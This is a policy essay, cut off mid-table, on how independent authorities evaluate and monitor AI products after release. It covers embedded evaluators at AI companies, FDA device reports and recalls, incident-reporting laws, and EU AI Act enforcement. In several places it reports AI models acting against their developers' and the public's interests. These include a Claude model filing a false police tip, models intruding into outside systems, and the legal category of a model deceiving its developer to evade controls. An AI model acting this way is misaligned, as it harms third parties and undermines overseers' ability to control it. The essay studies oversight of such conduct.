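| The authority repeats the tests | The product, computing power and test cases the maker hasn't seen | Testers, and specialists to supply the correct answers | Some tests cost too much to repeat |
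| An accredited outsider audits the file | The unredacted file, quality records and answers to questions | Auditors who understand both the product and the rules | The maker often pays, and the auditor may never run the product |
| Evaluators work inside the company | Internal models, training records, monitoring data and employees | A small expert team for weeks or months, with strong security | Without a legal right of access, the company sets the terms |

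Repeating the tests on new cases deals with both easy tests and selective reporting, and is feasible for X-ray software. VUNO's two tests used 1,916 scans in total. If three radiologists each spent a minute per scan on a new set of that size, labelling would take about 96 hours of their combined time. Doing the same for all 265 or so AI devices that the FDA authorises each year would occupy about 13 radiologists full time, not counting the work of collecting the scans. The agency could save work by reusing a hidden set for similar products, but makers who learned their scores could gradually tune their software to that set.

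For frontier models, even a well-funded authority may be unable to repeat every test. Before releasing its downloadable gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained them to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment for such experiments. The company therefore asked outsiders to review its methods and results, changed the experiment in response, and gave reasons where it rejected their advice. Such a review can expose a bad method, but the reviewers still have to trust that the company reported the experiment accurately.

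Accredited outsiders can do more than review paperwork. Under the AI Act, a notified body that isn't satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself. The Illinois audits are narrower and mainly cover whether a company complied with the law and its own framework. In either case, accreditation works only if somebody has defined what a competent auditor should know, which is much easier for medical devices than for frontier models.

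### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testing a finished model can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version couldn't have caught them. Some risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings. METR describes an exercise in which a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which the company couldn't have disclosed in a file before it knew about them.

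In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but can't veto their conclusions.

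METR had less freedom in an earlier review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The terms let Anthropic block publication, though it made no redactions.

METR's first study with deeper access produced more information, but outsiders can check less of it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. The evaluators concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October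 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The evaluators kept the right to disclose the redactions and to list, in general terms, what was missing.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a limited task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
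|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by rewards) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
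| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but it may not ask for them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its limits as essential.

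Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter conditions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Even so, these terms are less restrictive than those of November 2025, when OpenAI required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything.

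OpenAI's terms for its four assessors fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage anyone who wanted to raise a concern quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

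*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison Anthropic's chief executive made between METR and bank examiners. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed the social ties, and its criticism of the February risk report suggests that they don't prevent it from publishing unwelcome findings. That doesn't answer the point about authority, because a bank can't remove its examiners, whose right to be there comes from the law.

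Embedded evaluators also become targets for attackers. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Any authority that collected unredacted files from several AI companies would need even better protection, since one break-in could expose every company's files.

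The redactions have already caused a dispute with the British Parliament. On 27 November, a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about METR's report and requested the full version. Pip White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial secrecy was no reason to deny the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December.

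Byrne's distinction between publishing evidence and showing it to a public body is the best argument for a duty to file evaluators' full reports. An authority could then check METR's reasoning without giving competitors the details. This would address only part of Cotra's case for openness, because Cotra also argues that companies need to learn from one another's safety work and that independent scientists should be able to judge the evaluators.

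## How well failures are noticed once a product is in use

Even a complete file describes a product before most of its users have tried it. Once the product is in use, the authority learns of a failure only if someone notices it, attributes it to the AI and reports it, and an official reads the report and sees that it matters. Otherwise, the authority can't use its powers to deal with the problem.

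### From a missed diagnosis to an authority

Suppose, using invented numbers, that X-ray software fails to flag 100 collapsed lungs in a year. Radiologists find 90 of them when they read the scans later in the day, but miss the other ten. In most of the 90 cases the delay looks like an ordinary backlog, and someone asks why the software didn't raise an alarm in only 20. Five of those people tell the maker, which investigates and decides that two of the cases meet the legal test for a report to the FDA. The agency therefore hears of 2% of the failures, and of none of the ten that radiologists also missed.

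Other products lose failures at different steps.

| Step | X-ray software | Software that ranks job applicants | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The radiologist may overlook the same collapse | The employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed | The user may believe a wrong answer |
| Attribute | The delay looks like a backlog | The applicant may not know that software was involved | The fault may lie with the model, the product built on it or the user's wording |
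| Report | Staff are busy, and the patient recovered | The applicant has no evidence | The user tries again or gives up |
| Read | One report doesn't show whether the fault is common | A single complaint can't reveal a pattern | Most complaints go to the company |

Requiring a person to check the software's output doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice its mistakes. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) covers a talk by Marcus Schabacker, who heads ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit. He used the example of a clinician who glances at an X-ray that AI has already interpreted. The hospital can record that the review took place, but it would have to audit a sample of reviews to learn how often reviewers catch serious errors.

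American law also requires less reporting from hospitals than from manufacturers. A hospital must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but it can choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. The manufacturer must report such a malfunction if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, but it can do so only if it learns of the malfunction.

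### Why reports don't give a failure rate

To turn a number of reports into a failure rate, an authority needs to know how often people used the product and what share of its failures they reported:

failure rate = reports ÷ (uses × share of failures reported)

An authority usually knows only how many failures were reported, not how many times a product was used or what share of its failures users reported. Suppose product A has 40 reports from 4 million uses and product B has 10 from 100,000. If users reported every failure, A would fail once in 100,000 uses and B once in 10,000, so B would be worse despite having fewer reports. But if A's users reported only 1% of failures and B's users reported half, A would fail once in 1,000 uses and B once in 5,000, so A would be worse.

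A rise in reports may mean that the product has become worse, that more people have bought it, or that staff have become more careful about reporting. Robotaxis are a rare case in which both use and failures are measured fairly well, because operators count their miles and have to report crashes.

### What the FDA's reports on AI devices contain

The FDA collects reports on medical devices in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines MAUDE reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. It links 943 reports to 823 devices, all cleared by comparison with an earlier product.

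Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. One is a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms, and most of its reports concern wrong identifications. The other is a blood glucose monitor that people use at home with a phone app. (The article also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. Its own table contradicts this, since the four most reported types of device make up only 82%.)

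This doesn't make the two products the worst. Babic and colleagues point out that nobody knows how often people used them and that their makers may be more conscientious about reporting. Many of the glucose monitor's reports describe users' own mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A platform for monitoring patients' heart rates had only two reports, but both times it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

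The reports often lack the facts an investigator would need first, and the gaps are larger than for medical devices in general.

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(For the second row, the counts that the article gives for AI devices, 610 of 943, come to 65%.)

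The location of a failure matters more for AI than for most equipment, because the same software can work well in one hospital and badly in another. If reports leave out the location, an official can't tell whether ten of them came from ten hospitals or from one with an unusual scanner.

The report categories can also mislead. Makers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions and two as deaths, but both death reports stated that the device was not involved. In another case, a heart test gave a patient a false all-clear, and the maker reported an injury but later found that one of its human analysts had made the mistake. The database therefore includes some events that the AI didn't cause, in addition to missing many that it did.

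The main problem is that some AI failures show up only across many patients, and better forms would not fix that. If a program gives someone an 80% chance of having a disease and the person turns out to be healthy, the program may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. No doctor treating just one of them could have known this, so nobody would have filed a report. The same is true of software that misses more cases in women than in men.

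Some poor products also produce no event to report. If a triage tool is useless, doctors may just ignore it.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA an update every three months if they have substantially changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed. Makers would also check that similar patients get similar results, and report how well the device works for different groups. They also suggest a label, like those on food, listing the kinds of people on whom the maker trained and tested the device. For serious injuries and deaths, they would like an independent investigation before anyone files a report.

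The quarterly update is a good way to reveal changes the maker knows about. It wouldn't help when a hospital buys a new scanner and tells nobody, and Babic and colleagues accept that some changes will escape the maker's notice. Independent investigation would make the reports more reliable but slower, so the authority should probably get a first notice immediately and the findings later.

### What recalls can and can't tell

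A recall means either that a failure was noticed and reported through every step of the chain, or that the maker found the failure itself. Two studies have counted recalls of AI medical devices in the United States and examined whether weak testing before release makes recalls more likely: *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026).

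| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Recalls up to | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Unit of counting | Each pairing of a recall number with a device: 182 events | Each device, once |
| Timing | 43.4% of events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Comparison | No reported clinical validation against some | Missing information on clinical studies against a reported study |
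| Result | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

Lee and colleagues' method counts one fault several times if it leads to several recall numbers or affects several devices. Recalled devices averaged three events each. The 43.4% is therefore the share of recall events, not of devices, that fell in a device's first year. The study estimates that only about 3.4% of all devices had a recall that soon. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearance, and the 3.4% better indicates how many devices an early expiry date would catch.

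Of the 182 events, 108 (59.3%) were still unresolved at the end of the study, 20 of them after more than three years. This could mean that faulty devices were still in use, or that the maker had fixed them but the paperwork was unfinished.

An odds ratio of 2.8 means the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it, after allowing for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. A hazard ratio compares how quickly recalls occur, so Ren and colleagues' estimate of 1.39 means a recall rate 39% higher, but the interval includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. They still describe it as an increased risk because they required only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1.

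The raw figures in the two studies are closer than these results suggest. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 30 of the 398 devices that had no clinical study or no information about one (7.5%), compared with 13 of the 505 that had a study (2.6%), an unadjusted odds ratio of about 3.1. The difference is smaller in their model, which includes more than 30 characteristics and is designed to shrink weak effects towards zero. One of those characteristics is whether anyone had reported problems with the device. If poor testing lets faults through, and those faults lead first to reports and then to a recall, adjusting for the reports removes part of the effect of poor testing from the estimate.

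Neither study can prove that more testing would have prevented recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also design better software or make simpler products. Recall rates also differed greatly by kind of product. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of those that were software alone.

A recall also requires someone to find the fault. Lee and colleagues found that publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices in their study but accounted for 91.8% of the recall events. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. But a large company may also have more customers to discover its faults and more staff to investigate them. Choosing between these explanations would require data on how many times the devices were used, which neither study has.

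Many recalls can therefore be a sign that oversight works. A company that searches its data for mistakes will probably recall more products than one that waits for complaints, and its customers will be safer. A device may have no recalls because it is sound or because nobody is checking it.

Ren and colleagues' figures also suggest that the reporting systems contributed little. They searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers publish in 18 European countries, and found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. Some of these devices' makers may have found the fault themselves, which would be reassuring. The search may also have missed reports that used a different product name.

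*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examines the causes of 162 recalls among 878 AI devices. Makers attributed 68 of the recalls (42%) to software design, compared with 7% of recalls of other devices that took the same route to market. In another 37 cases (23%), the maker was still investigating. None of the 162 had "software in the use environment" as its cause, the category closest to a program that works in the laboratory but fails in a particular hospital. Either such failures seldom lead to a recall or, as the gaps in MAUDE suggest, people seldom recognise them.

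### Who must report, and how soon

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting serious failures.

| Rule | What the company must report | Deadline | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA medical device reporting | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if repeated | 30 days, or five working days if the public needs urgent protection | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure | From December 2027 at the earliest |
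| EU Code of Practice: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days; ten for a death; five for a cybersecurity breach; two for critical infrastructure | Yes, for companies that signed it |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |

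Each of these reporting periods starts when the company learns of the incident or concludes that one has occurred. A short deadline can speed up a report, but it can't make a company notice a failure sooner, and a company that monitors its product badly may never find anything to report.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The maker has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Businesses that use the system must also monitor it and tell the maker about serious incidents. These duties should uncover failures that never lead to a complaint, but the maker still chooses most of the measurements. A company that sells hiring software could monitor how often the system crashes without checking whether it rejects good applicants.

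Under Article 73, the maker can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. This rule matters for software because a company that quickly installs a corrected version could destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, since makers already report harm to health under the EU's Medical Device Regulation. That regulation also requires makers to report when less serious incidents become significantly more frequent or severe, if this could change the balance of a device's benefits and risks. This requirement answers part of Babic and colleagues' criticism, but makers can meet it only if they have a reliable count of incidents.

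The American state laws cover much rarer events. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of the model, and someone dies or is injured
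- the model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The last category is unusual because it requires a report before anyone has been hurt. It is also the hardest to detect, since the developer has to notice that its own model has deceived it. California also lets members of the public report incidents, so employees of other companies and outside researchers can file a report when the developer does not.

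### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, a Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic took more than two months to find out, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026).

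The police marked the tip as spam. They couldn't have identified it as an AI failure because it looked like any other message. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to its model, so noticing the failure depended on the company checking its own records.

WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) lists the incident as one of several in which AI models acted in unintended ways on real websites during tests. The delay is more worrying in one respect because no customer was involved. A developer can see everything its model does when it runs the model itself, but may see much less when another company has built the model into a product. But a customer might have complained within days, while nobody outside Anthropic had any reason to ask about this tip. One harmless form is also easy to miss among a huge number of test actions, so the case is weak evidence about how quickly the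 company would notice serious harm.

The reporting deadlines would have made little difference in the case of the tip, which injured nobody and seems to fit none of California's four categories. Even a 72-hour limit wouldn't have started until Anthropic discovered what had happened. A duty to search the records of a model's actions at set intervals would do more. A deadline might, however, have shortened OpenAI's months of silence about its model's intrusion into an Australian government website, if the company already knew about the intrusion when that silence began.

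### The FDA's work on monitoring devices in use

The FDA has been moving towards measuring performance directly instead of waiting for reports, but most of this work is at an early stage. In January 2025, it issued draft guidance that makers of AI devices should generally have a plan to monitor performance after release. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the agency's warning that performance "may change or degrade over time".

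Later that year, the FDA asked the public how to detect such changes, as reported in *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency acknowledged that tests on past data can't reliably predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It asked which measures hospitals and device makers use, where the data come from, and what result should trigger a closer look.

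Some companies answered that the FDA needs no new rules. RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that they pointed to the quality systems makers must already run, which cover complaints, customer feedback and faulty products. Relying on these systems would avoid duplicate paperwork, but a complaints system misses errors that users don't notice.

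In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published another discussion paper, this time on devices that use generative AI, and again asked for views on monitoring after release. Monitoring may be the first chance to learn whether a device helps patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial.

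The most concrete step is the FDA's contract with ECRI to monitor how AI devices perform in real use, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December. According to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026), ECRI will analyse data from a group of American hospitals over more than 12 months and publish it on public dashboards. Hospital recruitment runs until March 2027, so results are unlikely before 2028.

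Pooling data from several hospitals could make failures much easier to detect, because one hospital sees too few cases. Suppose X-ray software normally misses 4.5% of collapsed lungs, as VUNO's did in its test, and the rate then doubles to 9%. A hospital with 50 collapsed lungs a year would expect two or three misses before the change and four or five after it. If it raised the alarm at six misses, it would have a false alarm in about one year in 40, but would detect the doubling within a year only 29% of the time. Ten such hospitals would have 500 cases between them. If they raised the alarm at 32 misses, they would detect the doubling within a year about 98% of the time and still have few false alarms.

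This works only if all ten hospitals compare the software's output with the final diagnosis and the change affects all of them. If one hospital's new scanner caused the problem, results from the other nine would make it harder to see in the total, so ECRI would also need to look at each hospital's results separately.

ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. HIT Consultant reports that the network accepts reports of near misses and false statements by AI tools, including tools that may not count as medical devices. It could therefore pick up failures that no law requires anyone to report, but it again depends on staff noticing them.

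The hospitals that join the FDA project will probably be those that already have the staff and records to check their software. A small hospital that relies on the same software because it has few radiologists is less likely to take part, and its patients may differ from those in the data.

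## Why an independent authority finds it harder to intervene after release

Once an authority notices a failure, it still has to get the product corrected or taken off the market. This tends to be harder after release than before, even when the defect is the same.

### One defect found at two different times

Suppose a company's X-ray software misses 5% of collapsed lungs on most scanners but 30% on one brand of portable scanner.

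Two weeks before the planned launch, an FDA reviewer notices that the company's test included only ten scans of collapsed lungs from the portable scanner, and that the software missed three of them. This is weak evidence, but it is enough for the agency to put the submission on hold and ask for more scans. The company collects them, finds the fault and retrains the model, or it tells hospitals not to use the software with that scanner. The launch is delayed by a few months, and the defect harms nobody.

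Now suppose nobody spotted the problem, and 400 hospitals have used the software for two years. Each sees 50 collapsed lungs a year, ten of them on the portable scanner. Of these 4,000 portable-scanner cases a year, the software misses 1,200 instead of the 200 expected at its normal rate. Over two years, it has missed an additional 2,000 patients. If radiologists later found nine in ten of them, 200 went undiagnosed. Then one hospital tells the FDA that the software missed three of its last ten collapsed lungs on the portable scanner.

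| | Two weeks before launch | Two years after launch |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the authority does nothing | The product stays off the market | The product stays on the market |
| What three misses in ten lead to | A request that the company must answer before it can sell | A complaint that the company can put down to chance |
| Who has the evidence | The company | The company and 400 hospitals |
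| What hospitals lose without the software | Nothing they already rely on | A tool they have organised their work around |
| Who may be at fault | The company | The company, the hospital, the scanner's maker or the radiologist |
| What happens during an appeal | The company can't sell | The company can often keep selling |
| Which version is at issue | One | Several, with different hospitals using different ones |

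### How each obstacle arises

If the software missed only 5% of collapsed lungs, a hospital would see three or more misses in ten cases about 1.2% of the time. With 400 hospitals, four or five would see such a result every year by chance, so one hospital's result is not strong evidence of a fault. The company can point this out and may sincerely believe that nothing is wrong. To show otherwise, the FDA would have to collect results from many hospitals, whereas before launch it could leave that work to the company.

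Even with better evidence, an authority still finds it harder to intervene after release if some doubt remains. Suppose officials have studied everything available and think there is a 30% chance that a suspected defect is real. An approval law would keep the software off the market because of that doubt, but after release the burden of proof usually falls on the authority, so the software stays on sale.

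After launch, the company also has less reason to answer questions quickly, because a slow answer no longer costs it sales, though it may still be fined. Officials can demand records from the company and the hospitals if they know what to ask for.

Banning the software can harm patients once hospitals depend on it. Even on the portable scanner, the software correctly flags 2,800 of the 4,000 collapsed lungs each year. If the FDA told hospitals to switch it off for that scanner, those 2,800 patients would wait in the normal queue. Some hospitals may have cut night staff since buying the software, so the wait could be longer than it was before they had it. A warning to read every image from the portable scanner promptly might protect patients better, but it depends on 400 hospitals following it.

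Several parties can share the blame. The company may say that the hospital should have checked the software when it bought the scanner, and the hospital may reply that the instructions did not require this. Similar disputes arise over cars. In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Texas and killed a woman. Investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed, according to *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026). An authority that had ordered a recall straight after the crash might have blamed the wrong party.

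Even an appeal that a company is certain to lose can be profitable if sales continue during the case. If the software earns $2 million a month and the appeal costs $200,000 a month, the company comes out $1.8 million ahead for each month of delay. Before launch, it would pay the same legal costs and earn nothing. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, see this risk in providers' right to contest a European Commission decision that a model poses systemic risk. They consider the right essential as a check on the Commission's mistakes, but expect providers "with deep pockets" to use it to delay the stricter rules. The incentive is weaker where an order stays in force during the appeal, as Commission decisions do by default, though a court can suspend them.

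The product keeps changing while the authority investigates it. If the company updates its software every three months, it will release nine new versions during a 28-month inquiry. The company can say that the latest version fixes the fault, and the authority then has to test again. If nobody has kept the old versions, it may be impossible to find out what the software did to earlier patients.

Finally, nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded. Users can also remove the safeguards from their copies. An authority can still act against a business that uses a banned copy, but it would have to find each such business.

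### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general pattern, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive.

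The X-ray example shows both halves of the dilemma. Before launch, the company could have excluded the portable scanner by adding a sentence to its instructions, but the only sign of a problem was three misses in ten scans. After two years, the 400 hospitals have records of 8,000 relevant cases between them. Combining those records would show the defect beyond reasonable doubt, but by then all 400 hospitals depend on the software.

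Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can easily correct if they turn out to be mistaken, and then looking for the mistakes. He didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. Staged release follows the same reasoning. His advice also favours hosted models over downloadable ones, since a developer can change a hosted model at any time.

The dilemma is a general tendency and does not hold for every product. The X-ray defect could have been found before launch with a few more scans from the portable machine. Software also doesn't become technically harder to change with age, the way a road network does. Most of the difficulty comes from contracts, staffing, habits and political support, and an authority can influence some of these.

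### What the EU AI Office can do

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity, backed by fines.

| Article of the AI Act | Power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | At any time |
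| 92 | Evaluate a model, using outside experts if needed, with access that can include source code | If the information is insufficient, or an official panel of scientists warns of a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | If the provider breaks the rules or the model poses a serious systemic risk |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | If the provider broke the rules, or refused information, access or a required measure, intentionally or through negligence |

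(Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3% limit for all of these.)

The powers don't yet apply to every model. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm WSGR.

The office still prefers compliance dialogues and will use its formal powers only where these aren't enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Act also allows settlements. If a provider offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle without a formal finding that they broke the rules. With a settlement, an authority with few staff doesn't have to prove a violation or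 defend its decision on appeal. But the public may never learn whether the company did anything wrong, and other companies get no ruling to follow.

The first formal step came on 24 August, when the office sent providers a "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports more than 30 recipients, though the Commission doesn't seem to have named them.

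On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall AI models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The EU AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. It did so after finding the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

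All the formal steps reported by late November were requests for information. That is understandable after less than four months, because an authority that ordered a recall without good evidence would probably lose in court. But four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. If the EU had required approval before release, the companies would have had to answer such questions to get it.

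The office now has more ways to learn things that companies don't volunteer. Mätzler notes that it has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build on other companies' models. The signatories of an open letter that Uuk summarises, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want stronger powers because the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check a company's claims about its computing power and test results, and to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed.

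The office is short of staff. It has 145 people, including 34 who work on regulation and compliance and 38 who work on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). If more than 30 providers did receive requests, the office has about one compliance official for each. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, that recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

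A full case under the AI Act could take years, judging by a case under another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission opened DSA proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years later. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides. At the same pace, an AI Act case opened in October 2026 would reach preliminary findings in the spring of 2029, when the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

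### National market surveillance authorities

The AI Office oversees general-purpose models and some of the systems built on them. Market surveillance authorities in the member states oversee most other AI systems, such as hiring software from an independent company. Each state had to designate at least one such authority by 2 August 2025, and many missed the deadline.

Novelli and colleagues describe three ways a state could oversee AI. A new AI agency could recruit specialists but would know little about individual industries. An existing agency, such as a banking regulator, has that knowledge but might neglect other uses of AI. The third option is a centre of AI experts inside an existing agency. They expect this to work best in a country like Germany, but warn that the centre may struggle to recruit technical staff.

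According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), national authorities began enforcing the Act alongside the AI Office on 2 August 2026. They have had little to enforce so far because, although the bans and transparency rules apply, the main duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. Uuk reports that member states compared their experiences of market surveillance on 18 November at a meeting of the AI Board, which is made up of their representatives. Designating an authority is also much easier than equipping one. A small country could meet the legal requirement with a few officials who have never tested an AI system, and a company established there might face very little scrutiny.

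### From first harm to remedy

Three American and European cases give an idea of how long intervention takes in practice.

| Case | First harm | First official step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Autopilot | January 2018 | August 2021: NHTSA opens an investigation | Recall in December 2023; new inquiry into the recall from April 2024 |
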